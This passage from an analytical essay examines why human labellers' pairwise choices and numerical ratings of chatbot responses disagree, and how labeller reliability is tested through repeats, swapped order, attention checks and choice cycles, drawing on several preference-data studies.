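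The instructions also told labellers to prefer the shorter of two responses that were tied in every other respect. Labellers who followed this rule would all choose the same response without thinking it deserved a higher rating. Some of the consistent choices between equally rated responses may therefore be due to this rule.

### The same experts, two days apart

PPAINT, the dataset behind *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, covers Chinese paintings rather than text. Fifteen specialists from fine-arts academies judged 150 paintings, with five specialists for each of three categories (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures). They first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared the same paintings in pairs on the same qualities, answering "A wins", "tie" or "B wins".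 The break made them less likely to remember particular scores and copy their choices from them, but they had still seen all the paintings before.

The comparisons covered 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category. With five experts, five qualities and three categories, this gave 45,900 choices to compare with 3,750 ratings.

The main result is that the experts agreed with each other more in their choices than in their ratings. The researchers ranked each expert's 50 paintings twice, once by that expert's ratings and once by that expert's choices. They turned the choices into a ranking with Elo, a chess scoring method in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. They then measured how closely the experts' rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. Averaged over all categories and qualities,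 W was 0.795 for the choices and 0.697 for the ratings.

These values measure agreement between experts, not whether each expert's choices matched their own ratings. Suppose two experts both chose painting A over B and B over C, but both rated C highest and A lowest. W would be 1 in each format because the experts agree completely, even though each chose the painting they had rated lower in every comparison. Nothing suggests that the real experts did this, but the W values alone cannot rule it out.

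The same limit applies to the paper's closest comparison of individual judgments. The researchers converted each expert's ratings into wins, ties and losses for the same 612 pairs. All five experts gave the same answer for 42.4 per cent of pairs when they chose, but for only 28.7 per cent when the answers came from their ratings. None of the paper's agreement figures is based on matching each expert's choice with that expert's own ratings for the same pair, which would directly give the rates of strict agreement, ties and reversals. The researchers plan to release every individual judgment, so others could calculate these rates.

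The five-point scale limits how often the chosen painting can have the higher rating, because an expert who rates 50 paintings with five numbers must give many of them the same number. Ties are fewest when the expert gives each rating to ten paintings, and even then 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 18 per cent, are tied. Some experts never answered "tie" in the comparisons. For them, the chosen painting could have the higher rating in at most 82 per cent of all possible pairs, however consistent their taste.

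### How close could the match be?

Labellers do not always give the same answer when they repeat a task, which limits how well ratings can match choices. The PPAINT experts judged 30 of their pairs twice, and each expert gave the same answer between 78 and 93 per cent of the time. Less specialised labellers may be less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, participants repeated 75 choices between two responses in a later session. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called a response much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

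The 68 per cent figure gives a rough upper limit on how often ratings can match choices. Suppose a labeller leans towards one response in every pair and picks it with probability p each time. Two choices on the same pair then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. Ratings that always favoured the response the labeller leans towards would match 80 per cent of the choices. If the leaning is stronger in some pairs than in others, the limit is lower. If the ratings are as unreliable as the choices, the expected match falls to 68 per cent.

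Bansal and colleagues' figure of 66 per cent, for pairs where both formats favoured a response, is close to the 68 per cent for repeated choices, although it compares different people. The two studies also used different prompts and responses, and with only 75 repeated choices, the 68 per cent could easily be ten points too high or too low. The similarity does not prove that unreliability explains all the reversals, but it does mean that a reversal rate of one in five, or even one in three, does not show that people want one thing when they choose and another when they rate.

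Dropping a few careless labellers would probably not remove this unreliability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how much each person's ratings varied within a single theme with how much they would have varied if that person had rated at random. Most people were more consistent than random, and consistency varied smoothly from person to person rather than separating them into a reliable group and an unreliable one.

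Agreement between choices and ratings depends at least as much on how different the two items are as on who judges them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants saw two images with captions and chose the one whose caption fitted better. The researchers checked whether the majority choice had the higher rating. They describe the participants' consistency as exceptionally high, and explain it partly by the wide rating gaps in many of the pairs, where most or all participants made the same choice. Reported agreement can therefore vary widely with how many close pairs a study includes. Bansal and colleagues took both responses from one model, so their figures describe a hard case, but a common one, because developers often collect choices between responses from the same model.

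The number of ties also depends on the scale. Many pairs that tie on a five-point scale would get different ratings on a finer one, and in some of them the chosen response would be rated lower. Researchers who use a fine scale must decide how small a gap counts as a tie, and no single cut-off suits every kind of material. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people's ratings of text and audio and found smaller differences between ratings for audio. It cautions that a cut-off chosen for text could wrongly turn audio preferences into ties or even reverse them.

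*Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) asked academics to choose between publication venues in pairs, then used an algorithm to infer each person's ranking of the venues from those choices. Only 3.3 per cent of choices contradicted the chooser's own inferred ranking, and 56 per cent of respondents had no contradictions at all. Part of this agreement is built in, because the algorithm fitted the rankings to the same choices that were used to test them. The result shows that a person's choices can largely fit a single order, but because nobody rated the venues, it does not show whether separate ratings would follow that order.

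A person's ratings can also conflict with one another, even when no choice is involved. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) looked for inconsistencies in the ratings that individual reviewers gave to papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. It found 55 pairs of reviews from 44 reviewers that were inconsistent under one definition, and 349 cases from 176 reviewers under another. The paper suggests that either the reviewers did a poor job or the qualities they were asked to rate could not express what they thought. The second explanation could also apply to a labeller who gives two responses the same rating for helpfulness and then chooses one for its tone.

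The table below counts only cases in which the choice favoured one item. The figures for Bansal and colleagues are calculated from their published tables, and those for Wang and colleagues from their published percentages.

| Study | Who gave the two labels | Strict agreement | Ties in the ratings | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, people | Different people; three labels combined | 40% | 40% | 21% |
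| Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | The same AI model | 27% | 56% | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same people, rating just before choosing; labels combined | Not reported; about 72–84% | 16% | Not reported; at most about 12% |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | The same experts, choosing two days after rating | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

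## Why choices and ratings come apart

A labeller's choice and ratings may disagree because one of them records the labeller's opinion inaccurately, or because choosing and rating lead the labeller to different opinions. A finer rating scale or more labels per response would help in the first case but not in the second.

### Two responses, one number

Whole-number ratings can hide a small difference. Suppose a labeller's exact opinion of poem A is 0.3 points above that of poem B, and they round each to the nearest whole number. If the two values are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the ratings tie 70 per cent of the time.

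A labeller who rounds to a coarse scale may give two responses the same rating despite preferring one, but will never rate the preferred one lower because of rounding. Rounding could therefore explain many of the pairs in Bansal and colleagues' human data in which labellers chose one response although the average ratings were equal. These pairs made up nearly half of all the disagreements between choices and ratings. Raters also gave a large share of responses a 7, the top of the scale, which made ties more likely because they could not rate a better response any higher. However, a coarse scale is a poor explanation for the pairs in which the chosen response had the lower rating.

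Some choices between equally rated responses are probably guesses, especially since the instructions discouraged "equal" as an answer. Asking a second group to choose between the same pairs could help separate guesses from small but real differences. If the chosen response is slightly better, the new group should also tend to pick it, and it should score higher on a finer rating scale. If the original choice was a guess, neither should happen reliably.

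### What a 5 means

Labellers also differ in how they turn opinions into numbers. A simple way to write this is

rating = a + b × s

where s is the labeller's opinion of the response, a is how lenient they are, and b is how much of the scale they use. Fixed values of a and b, with b positive, leave the order of one labeller's ratings unchanged, but the order can change when different people rate the two responses. If a strict labeller takes 0.7 points off a response worth 5 and a lenient one adds 0.7 to a response worth 4.5, the ratings are 4.3 and 5.2, and the worse response comes out ahead. The average scores of the most and least lenient labellers in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* were almost this far apart.

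Differences in leniency disappear if the same person rates both responses, or if researchers subtract each labeller's average from their ratings. A reversal that remains after both steps needs another explanation. In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, a correction like this raised agreement between raters only slightly, so most of their disagreement had other causes.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports that experts agreed more closely when choosing between paintings than when rating them, and presents this gap as a measure of how far choices avoid differences in scale use. But its main statistic, Kendall's W, compares rankings, and a strict expert and a lenient one who order the paintings identically have identical rankings. Leniency therefore cannot explain the gap. Ties in the ratings and random error could both contribute to it. The gap appeared in 14 of the 15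 combinations of painting category and quality, and it tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. It remained when the researchers gave both formats the same number of judgments.

People may disagree about what the scale is supposed to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could give the same answers every time, so repeating the task would not expose the difference. Subtracting averages would not remove it either. Researchers would have to ask labellers how they understood the word, or check whether groups of labellers judge the same kinds of response differently.

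A single labeller's standard can also drift. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues argue in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999) that how good a value seems depends on the range a person has in mind. Test scores of 590 and 610 should seem further apart to someone who thinks scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who thinks they run from 400 to 800. Labellers learn the range of chatbot responses as they work, so an average response may get a 6 after twenty poor ones and a 4 after twenty good ones. If drift causes a reversal, the error should depend on what the labeller saw beforehand and shrink when they rate the two responses back to back.

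### Random error

Even a labeller with an infinitely fine rating scale and a fixed standard will judge the same response differently at different times. They may overlook a mistake on one reading and notice it on the next. In the baseline with a single latent score, this variation makes choices and ratings disagree in almost half of close pairs.

Random error produces reversals in both directions. Suppose a labeller chooses A over B with probability p and rates A higher with probability q, with independent errors and no ties. The chances of the two possible reversals are then:

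chooses A but rates B higher: p(1 − q)

chooses B but rates A higher: (1 − p)q

If a labeller chooses A with probability p and rates A higher with probability q, the chance of choosing A but rating B higher minus the chance of the opposite reversal is p − q. At a latent gap of 1 in the baseline, p is 0.73 and q is 0.76, so the two chances are about 18 and 20 per cent. But if choices are much more reliable than ratings, noise alone can make one reversal far more common than the other. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.6, the chances are 36 and 6 per cent, although the labeller favours A in both formats. Reversals that mostly run one way are therefore weak evidence that the labeller's opinion has changed. A labeller who usually chooses A but usually rates B higher would be stronger evidence.

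In Bansal and colleagues' human data, labellers chose response 1 but rated response 2 higher in 6.4 per cent of pairs, and did the opposite in 7.8 per cent. This near balance could come from noise, but it could also arise if choosers consistently cared more about accuracy and raters more about style. The numbers 1 and 2 record only a response's position, so the reversals would still balance as long as the more accurate response was equally often in each position. Testing for such a difference would require sorting the pairs by which response was more accurate.

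### Judging responses side by side

Some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them to. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, proposed that these qualities count for more when people see two options together (joint evaluation) than when they see one at a time (separate evaluation).

In his first study, 116 students imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the torn one. When each student saw only one, the average offer was higher for the intact one, although the evidence for that difference alone was weak (p = 0.1). Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

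A second study asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one ($33,200 against $31,200). Students who saw only one offered more to the candidate with good grades ($32,700 against $26,800). They also said they had a much better idea of how good the grades were than of how much experience the number of programs represented. Both groups answered in dollars, so the difference came from whether students saw the candidates together or separately, not from a change of scale.

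Hsee also removed and created reversals by changing what students knew about an attribute. In one experiment, 202 students priced CD players. One player had less sound distortion (0.003 per cent against 0.01) and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Without further information, students who saw both players offered more for the clearer one, while those who saw only one offered more if it was the player that held more discs. Students who were told that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent offered more for the clearer player whether they saw one or both. A separate study with televisions created a reversal. When the scores for picture clarity and warranty were unexplained, students offered more for the television with the clearer picture whether they saw one or both. When they were told that the warranty score meant months, those who saw only one television offered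 more if it had the longer warranty.

Random error does not easily explain these results, because it should not change which product gets the higher average offer. The results also count against importance as the only explanation, because learning the usual range of distortion should not change how much a buyer cares about sound.

Another study comes closer to comparing choices with ratings. As Hsee and colleagues describe it, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) asked people to imagine settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people saw both, 75 per cent found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71 per cent rated the equal one higher. People can see at once whether a settlement is equal, but it is harder for them to judge how good $600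 is without an alternative.

Noise alone could not produce those figures in a population with fixed but differing tastes, provided errors are equally likely in both directions and each format has the same noise for everyone. Under those assumptions, at most 62.5 per cent would rate the equal settlement higher, which is below the reported 71. To reach that maximum, the 75 per cent who chose the unequal settlement would have to prefer it only slightly and rate so noisily that half of them (37.5 per cent of the total) rated the equal one higher, and the other 25 per cent would always have to rate the equal one higher. Sampling error aside, the study therefore suggests a real change of opinion. But it switched from choosing to rating at the same time as it switched from joint to separate evaluation, so it cannot show which change caused it.

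In a chatbot response, a truncated sentence or an insult is obvious on its own, but an omission is hard to notice unless another response includes the missing point. So choices may favour a thorough response with a visible flaw, while separate ratings favour an incomplete one without such flaws. If so, giving raters a list of what a complete answer contains should bring their ratings closer to the choices, as giving them the range of distortion did for the CD players.

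### How choosing changes the weights

Having to pick one option may also change how much each quality counts. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) compared choosing with *matching*, in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. Hsee and colleagues describe an example with two candidates for an engineering job:

| | Technical score | Human relations score |
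|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 86 | 76 |
| Candidate B | 78 | 91 |

Most participants who chose between A and B picked A. In the matching task, participants filled in a missing score to make the two equally good. If a participant wrote 90 for A's missing technical score, 86 would have been too low to match B, so that participant would have preferred B. Most answers implied a preference for B. The usual explanation is the *prominence effect*, in which people give the most important quality, here technical skill, more weight when choosing than when matching.

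A shift of 10 percentage points in weight can be enough to reverse the preference. A leads by 8 points on technical skill and B by 15 on human relations. If technical skill has weight w and human relations 1 − w, A scores higher overall when 8w > 15(1 − w), which means w is above 15/23, or about 65 per cent. A person who gave technical skill a weight of 70 per cent when choosing and 60 per cent when matching would therefore favour A in the first task and B in the second.

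The effect may be weaker for labellers because they rate responses rather than match them. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, compared several tasks using options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. Participants favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when they chose or said how strongly they preferred one, less often when they rated the options, and least often when they matched them or gave them a monetary value. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* explains the effect by the purpose of the task. The most important attribute gets more weight when people try to tell options apart than when they try to make them equal. Rating a response does not directly require either, which may be why ratings fall in the middle.

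Suppose labellers care most about accuracy and compare an accurate but cold response with a friendly one that contains a small mistake. Under the prominence effect, the accurate response should do better in choices than in ratings. Unlike the effect of joint evaluation, this difference should remain when labellers rate the two responses side by side. Wang and colleagues had labellers do this just before choosing, and reversals made up at most about 12 per cent of the pairs with an overall preference. This limits how large a prominence effect their data could show, although rating first may have hidden one.

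A change in weights and random error both reverse close pairs more easily than clear ones. If candidate A led by 20 points on technical skill instead of 8, A would win at any technical weight above 43 per cent, and the shift from 70 to 60 per cent would make no difference. Bansal and colleagues found that the average rating gap was smaller when the ratings and the choice favoured different responses. They suggest that when responses are close, labellers decide by particular qualities, such as accuracy more than coherence. The smaller gap fits that explanation, but random error would also produce it without any change in weights. The two explanations differ only in which close pairs they predict will reverse. A change in weights pushes the results in one direction and can reverse a pair only if each response is better in some respect, whereas random error can reverse a close pair even without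 such a trade-off.

### Reversals between bets

The best-known conflict between people's choices and the numbers they assign comes from experiments on gambling. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* describes the two kinds of bet used in them. A P-bet offers a good chance of a modest win, and a $-bet offers a larger win with a probability well below half. For example, the P-bet might offer a 90 per cent chance of $4 and the $-bet a 25 per cent chance of $16, with average winnings of $3.60 and $4.

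Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had participants choose between bets in pairs. About an hour later, participants saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one if they owned it. Many had chosen the bet with the likelier win (the P-bet) but asked a higher price for the one with the larger win (the $-bet).

Participants knew these decisions were imaginary, so economists could suspect them of answering carelessly. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They added real payments and controlled for misunderstandings, but the reversals persisted.

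A common explanation is the *compatibility hypothesis*. As Tversky puts it, a feature gets more weight when it is compatible with the form of the answer. A selling price is an amount of money, so people setting one give more weight to the amount a bet could pay, which favours the $-bet.

Ghafouri and colleagues cite the 1971 study of bets as a case where people choose A but rate B higher on a numerical scale, but its participants named prices for the bets rather than rating them. A quality score from 1 to 7 has no unit in common with the contents of a chatbot response, so compatibility should matter less for ratings than for prices. Fischer and Hawkins also found that, when the options involved no risk, prominence had a much stronger effect than simple compatibility between the scale and a feature.

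Even with bets, whether people see the options together or separately may matter more than whether they choose or set a price. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports two experiments that varied both. In both choices and prices, participants favoured high-variance gambles, such as $-bets, when they evaluated the gambles separately, and low-variance gambles when they evaluated them jointly. The original preference-reversal experiments changed the task and the presentation together, so they do not isolate the effect of choosing.

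### What labellers said about chatbot responses

Bansal and colleagues looked for causes in labellers' explanations. For 50 prompts, three people explained their choice between two responses, and other people explained their ratings of each response.

One prompt gave a long description of the video game series *Age of Empires* and asked what it was. One response summarised the description, while the other copied it almost word for word until it was cut off. All three choosers preferred the copy, citing reasons such as its depth and useful details. The raters gave the summary 4, 6 and 5, and the copy 2, 6 and 4. The rater who gave it a 2 wrote, "Response simply copies the input and is truncated." This fits Hsee's account, because the extra detail stands out when the responses are compared, while the copying is easy to see even when the response is read alone.

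A different explanation fits the prompt about "peeling", where choosers and raters favoured different responses. Raters compared the response with the instructions, while one chooser compared it with the alternative. Raters of the less successful response listed the ways it broke the rules, including its length and its repeated use of the characters' names. Neither response followed the rules, so choosers could not easily use them to decide. One chooser preferred the longer response because it turned the task into a riddle, and found the other "kind of boring in comparison".

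Bansal and colleagues link such cases to the density of the responses, but they describe the effect in opposite ways. In their abstract, they say that people rated denser responses higher and cared more about accuracy when choosing. In discussing the "peeling" example, they say that choosers liked the denser response and raters penalised it. None of the labellers' explanations for that example mentions density. Longer responses also had no general advantage in the wider human data. Chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and average length did not rise steadily with the rating.

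Random error could also explain the examples, because none of them has a clear result in both formats. For *Age of Empires*, the choosers were unanimous but the ratings overlapped. For "peeling", the ratings were far apart but the choosers split two to one. In a third example, about a counter-attack by Dayak warriors, the choosers again split two to one, and the ratings were 6, 7 and 5 for the first response and 7, 6 and 7 for the second. If one rater had given the second response a 6 instead of a 7, the rounded averages would have tied. The researchers also selected the examples to illustrate disagreements. Their explanations suggest plausible causes but cannot show how common any of them is.

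Choices and ratings agreed when one response contained an obvious error. Asked for Manchester United's record goal scorer, one response named Wayne Rooney and the other an invented "Sir. Ralph Chapman". All three choosers picked the Rooney response, and the raters gave it 7s and the other 1s. The invented name was no harder to detect on its own than next to the correct one.

### Rating both responses side by side

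Bansal and colleagues also asked labellers to score both responses from 1 to 7 while seeing them together. The order of these ratings disagreed with the order of the original, separate ratings in 58 per cent of 500 pairs. The researchers attribute this to labellers paying attention to different qualities when they see two responses.

This condition keeps the rating scale and changes only the presentation, as Hsee's studies did with prices. To tell what caused the 58 per cent, though, one would need two comparisons that the researchers do not report:

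| Labels compared | Task | Presentation | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings and choices | Different | Different | 59% |
| Separate ratings and side-by-side ratings | Same | Different | 58% |
| Side-by-side ratings and choices | Different | Same | Not reported |
| Two sets of separate ratings | Same | Same | Not reported |

The last comparison would show how often ratings disagree when nothing about the task changes. That figure could be high, since a fourth labeller's rating differed from the rounded average of the other three by 1.08 points on average, not much less than the gaps between responses with different ratings. If a second set of separate ratings also disagreed with the first in about 58 per cent of pairs, presentation would have no visible effect. If it disagreed in only 40 per cent, presentation would probably explain much of the difference.

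Comparing side-by-side ratings with choices would isolate the effect of having to choose. If side-by-side ratings agreed with choices much more often than separate ratings do, then how the outputs are presented would matter more than whether people rate or choose. Two comparisons can have the same rate of disagreement while disagreeing on different pairs, so the closeness of 58 and 59 per cent does not establish that presentation matters more.

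The 58 per cent also includes pairs where one set of ratings tied and the other did not. If the side-by-side ratings tied and favoured each response as often as the separate ratings did, but the two sets were unrelated, they would disagree in about 66 per cent of pairs. The two sets therefore agreed only a little more often than they would by chance, and their disagreement could reflect noise as much as a change of opinion. Bansal and colleagues do not say who gave the side-by-side ratings or how many ratings each response received, so differences between raters may also have contributed.

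### Constructed preferences or one noisy preference

Many psychologists think people often have no preference until they are asked for one, and then construct it from whatever considerations come to mind. Different questions bring different considerations to mind. On this view, a labeller who chooses one response and rates the other higher may have answered honestly both times, though neither answer reveals a true preference. On the noisy-preference view, by contrast, the labeller has one underlying score for each response, and the answers vary around it.

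The noisy-preference and constructed-preference views partly overlap. Ghafouri and colleagues describe people as having many considerations about a topic and drawing on a sample of them for each answer. If the sample varies at random, the result looks like noise around a stable average. They accept that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, since someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A that developers can reasonably train on. The noisy-preference view fails when the task affects which considerations people sample, because the average then depends on the question. It also fails when a labeller has no preference, as when rating a routine greeting.

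Hsee's CD player study is strong evidence that people construct preferences as they answer, because a single fact about distortion removed a reversal between average offers. The neighbour dispute study also supports this, since the majorities favoured different settlements by more than noise would easily explain. The research on bets offers some support. When experimenters pointed out the inconsistency and let participants change an answer, most kept both, which suggests the answers were not slips.

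But not all reversals between bets are stable. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether (1996) reduced them, and in some experiments with repetition and feedback, reversals occurred equally often in both directions, as expected from noise. Collins and James attribute the reversals to a combination of noisy choice and the way people give their answers. Labellers rarely get feedback that would teach them to answer consistently, so they may resemble participants in the early rounds of such experiments.

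For ordinary pairs of chatbot responses, random error and coarse scales can explain most of the mismatches measured so far. In Bansal and colleagues' data, people who chose between two responses agreed with a separate panel's ratings about as well as they agreed with another person's choices. Nobody has shown that a majority of labellers reliably chooses one chatbot response and reliably rates the other higher. The studies that found such reversals mostly used pairs designed so that one option was better on a quality that is easy to judge alone and the other was better on a quality that is hard to judge alone. Most responses from the same language model do not differ so clearly in this way.

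A direct test would use pairs of that kind, such as a thorough response with a visible typo and a clean response that leaves out an important step. Many labellers would judge each pair. Some would choose between the responses and the others would rate them, with half of the raters seeing both responses and half seeing only one. If the noisy-preference view is right, the same response should come out ahead in all three groups, by a smaller margin where the judgments are noisier. If seeing the responses together rather than separately changes labellers' opinions, the thorough response should come out ahead in the two groups that see both and behind in the group that sees only one. If there is a prominence effect, the choosers' judgments should differ from those of the raters who see both responses.

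## How labellers' behaviour is tested

Unreliable labellers could account for many of the mismatches between choices and ratings, so researchers need to know how often the same person gives conflicting answers when repeating the same task.

### Asking the same question twice

The simplest test is to show the labeller the same prompt and responses again, without their earlier answer, and calculate retest agreement. Exact matches are rare on a long rating scale, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest counting two ratings as the same if they are within, say, 15 points of each other out of 100. Guessing between two responses gives 50 per cent agreement. A labeller who stays near that level over many repeats either is not reading or has no preference, and researchers cannot tell which from the repeats alone.

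The 68 per cent retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from ten participants who repeated 75 choices after three days:

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is too small to establish that stronger preferences are more stable, though the idea is plausible, because the margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 22 points. The researchers still took the lower figure as a reason to drop every "slightly better" choice, which left their reward model with 291 of the 673 pairs that had a preference. That may have discarded useful data, since even at 58.6 per cent agreement, a labeller may pick the response they lean towards about 71 per cent of the time.

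Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use retest agreement to estimate how carefully someone works. They assume that a labeller judges a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. Two coin flips match half the time. Two careful answers match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for careful labellers changing their minds. This gives

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

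At 68 per cent agreement, η(1 − δ) is 0.36. This fits equally well with a labeller who judges every item carefully but often wavers (η = 1, δ = 0.64) and one who never wavers but pays attention to only 36 per cent of the items (η = 0.36, δ = 0). Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, which would suggest that the participants in the memory study were very careless. But those participants were judging answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so wavering seems at least as likely as carelessness.

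Companies more often have an expert judge some of the same pairs and count how often the labeller agrees. In the same model, the chance of agreement is (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how clearly labellers and the expert favour the same responses. If careful labellers and the expert would each pick the first response 70 per cent of the time, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. A perfectly careful labeller then agrees with the expert on 58 per cent of such pairs, compared with 50 per cent for someone flipping coins. On repeated items, a careful labeller with δ = 0.2 gives the same answer 90 per cent of the time. By Liu and colleagues' formulas, the expert check would need about 25 times as many items as the repeated-item test to estimate η equally well. With δ at 0.64, it would need about five times as many. They calculate that an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per labeller in three of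 the four preference datasets they examined.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, whose participants rated chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 100. They began with 136 pairs of similar items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. The prompts were identical in 135 of these pairs, but the responses were identical in only 65. In 44 of those 65, the same model had written both responses, and the ratings differed by 35 points on average. One person saw the prompt "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved content, such as greetings, that nobody could plausibly have a preference about, and that another 14 involved responses people could reasonably judge in more than one way.

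These cases show how far apart two ratings of the same response can be, but not how often such gaps occur, because the researchers selected cases where the ratings were at least 15 points apart. The rate of inconsistency depends on what counts as a repeat. Their main estimate is that ratings were inconsistent in 136 of 683 similar pairs (20 per cent), while an appendix that draws on a wider pool at the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55 per cent).

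Planned repeats avoid this problem at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Twenty repeats are enough to raise suspicion about a labeller who guesses throughout, but too few to rank labellers. A labeller whose true agreement is 80 per cent could easily score anywhere from 65 to 95 per cent.

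### Swapping the order and changing the words

A labeller who always picks the response on the left will agree with themselves perfectly on exact repeats of a pair. Researchers can catch this by showing the pair again with the positions swapped and counting how often the labeller still picks the same response. Labellers also change some answers through ordinary unreliability, so researchers need exact repeats for comparison. Someone who agrees with themselves on 68 per cent of exact repeats and 67 per cent of swapped ones shows no sign of favouring a position.

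Most studies randomise the order of responses and check whether one position wins more often, rather than showing pairs twice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found no such tendency among 300 labellers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, participants read or heard the responses one after the other and rated the later one higher, with an estimated order effect of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. But overall totals can hide individual habits. If half the labellers always picked the left response and half always picked the right, both positions would win equally often.

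To test the effect of wording, researchers ask people to judge two items that mean the same thing but use different words. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of the 281 cases where someone had rated both requests in a pair, the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

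The researchers attribute such differences to wording, but nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so many of the differences might have appeared even with identical wording. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22 per cent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3). That looks more like random error, or like wording that affected people in opposite ways. The averages for the reactor requests were 79.6 and 64.7, so people tended to see the first as worse. Either the wording swayed them or they noticed a difference in meaning that the researchers did not intend. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

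In four other pairs, the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other. People rated the supposedly worse request more than 15 points lower in 7.9 per cent of cases. This is harder to explain by wording, although some people may have disagreed with the researchers about which request was worse. In the researchers' own small survey, two of the 15 participants (about 13 per cent) gave equivalent items ratings at least 15 points apart.

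### Attention checks and what labellers read

An attention check is an item with an obvious answer, so failing it is good evidence that someone was not paying attention or had misunderstood the task. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, participants first compared a sensible response with a nonsensical one. Five of the 53 people in the text group and seven of the 53 in the audio group preferred the nonsensical response, and the researchers excluded them.

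Passing a check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because someone who guesses between two responses will pass half the time. If everyone who failed the text check was guessing, roughly five other people probably guessed and passed, about one in ten of those who remained. Four such checks would catch 15 of every 16 people who guess throughout. Even then, people who pass may be unreliable on close pairs, since attention checks are designed to be easy.

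de Langis and colleagues looked more directly at attention. They blurred the text, so that labellers had to move the mouse over words to read them, and recorded the movements. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. In 54 per cent of trials, labellers went back to a part they had already left. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38 per cent of trials and to the rejected one in 25 per cent. They also skipped more of the rejected response, mostly towards the end. So even with only two responses, a labeller may choose without having read all of both.

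This could contribute to mismatches between choices and ratings. Someone who rates a single response won't stop reading because another one looks better, so they may notice a late mistake or a useful final paragraph that a chooser missed. De Langis and colleagues tracked reading only when people made choices, so their data can't show whether this happens.

Their results also suggest that unusual reading may not be a sign of bad work. Labellers who disagreed with one another read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and went back and forth between the responses more often, but they read almost the same share of the words (57 per cent against 58). Difficult pairs probably cause both hesitation and disagreement, so a company that removed hesitant labellers' answers could mostly be removing difficult pairs.

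### Choices that go round in a circle

With three responses to a prompt, a labeller can choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Fixed scores can produce this cycle only if the choices are noisy. To look for cycles, researchers show labellers all three pairs, with other items in between, and count how often the choices form a cycle. Guessing produces one 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

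A labeller with one latent score for each response also produces some cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. If the scores are 2, 1.5 and 0, the Bradley-Terry model predicts cycles in about 12 per cent of cases, 6 per cent in each direction. The two directions are equally likely whatever the scores are. An occasional cycle is therefore weak evidence against a single latent score, but many cycles in the same direction would be stronger evidence. Such a pattern could arise if a labeller compared A with B on accuracy and C with A on tone.

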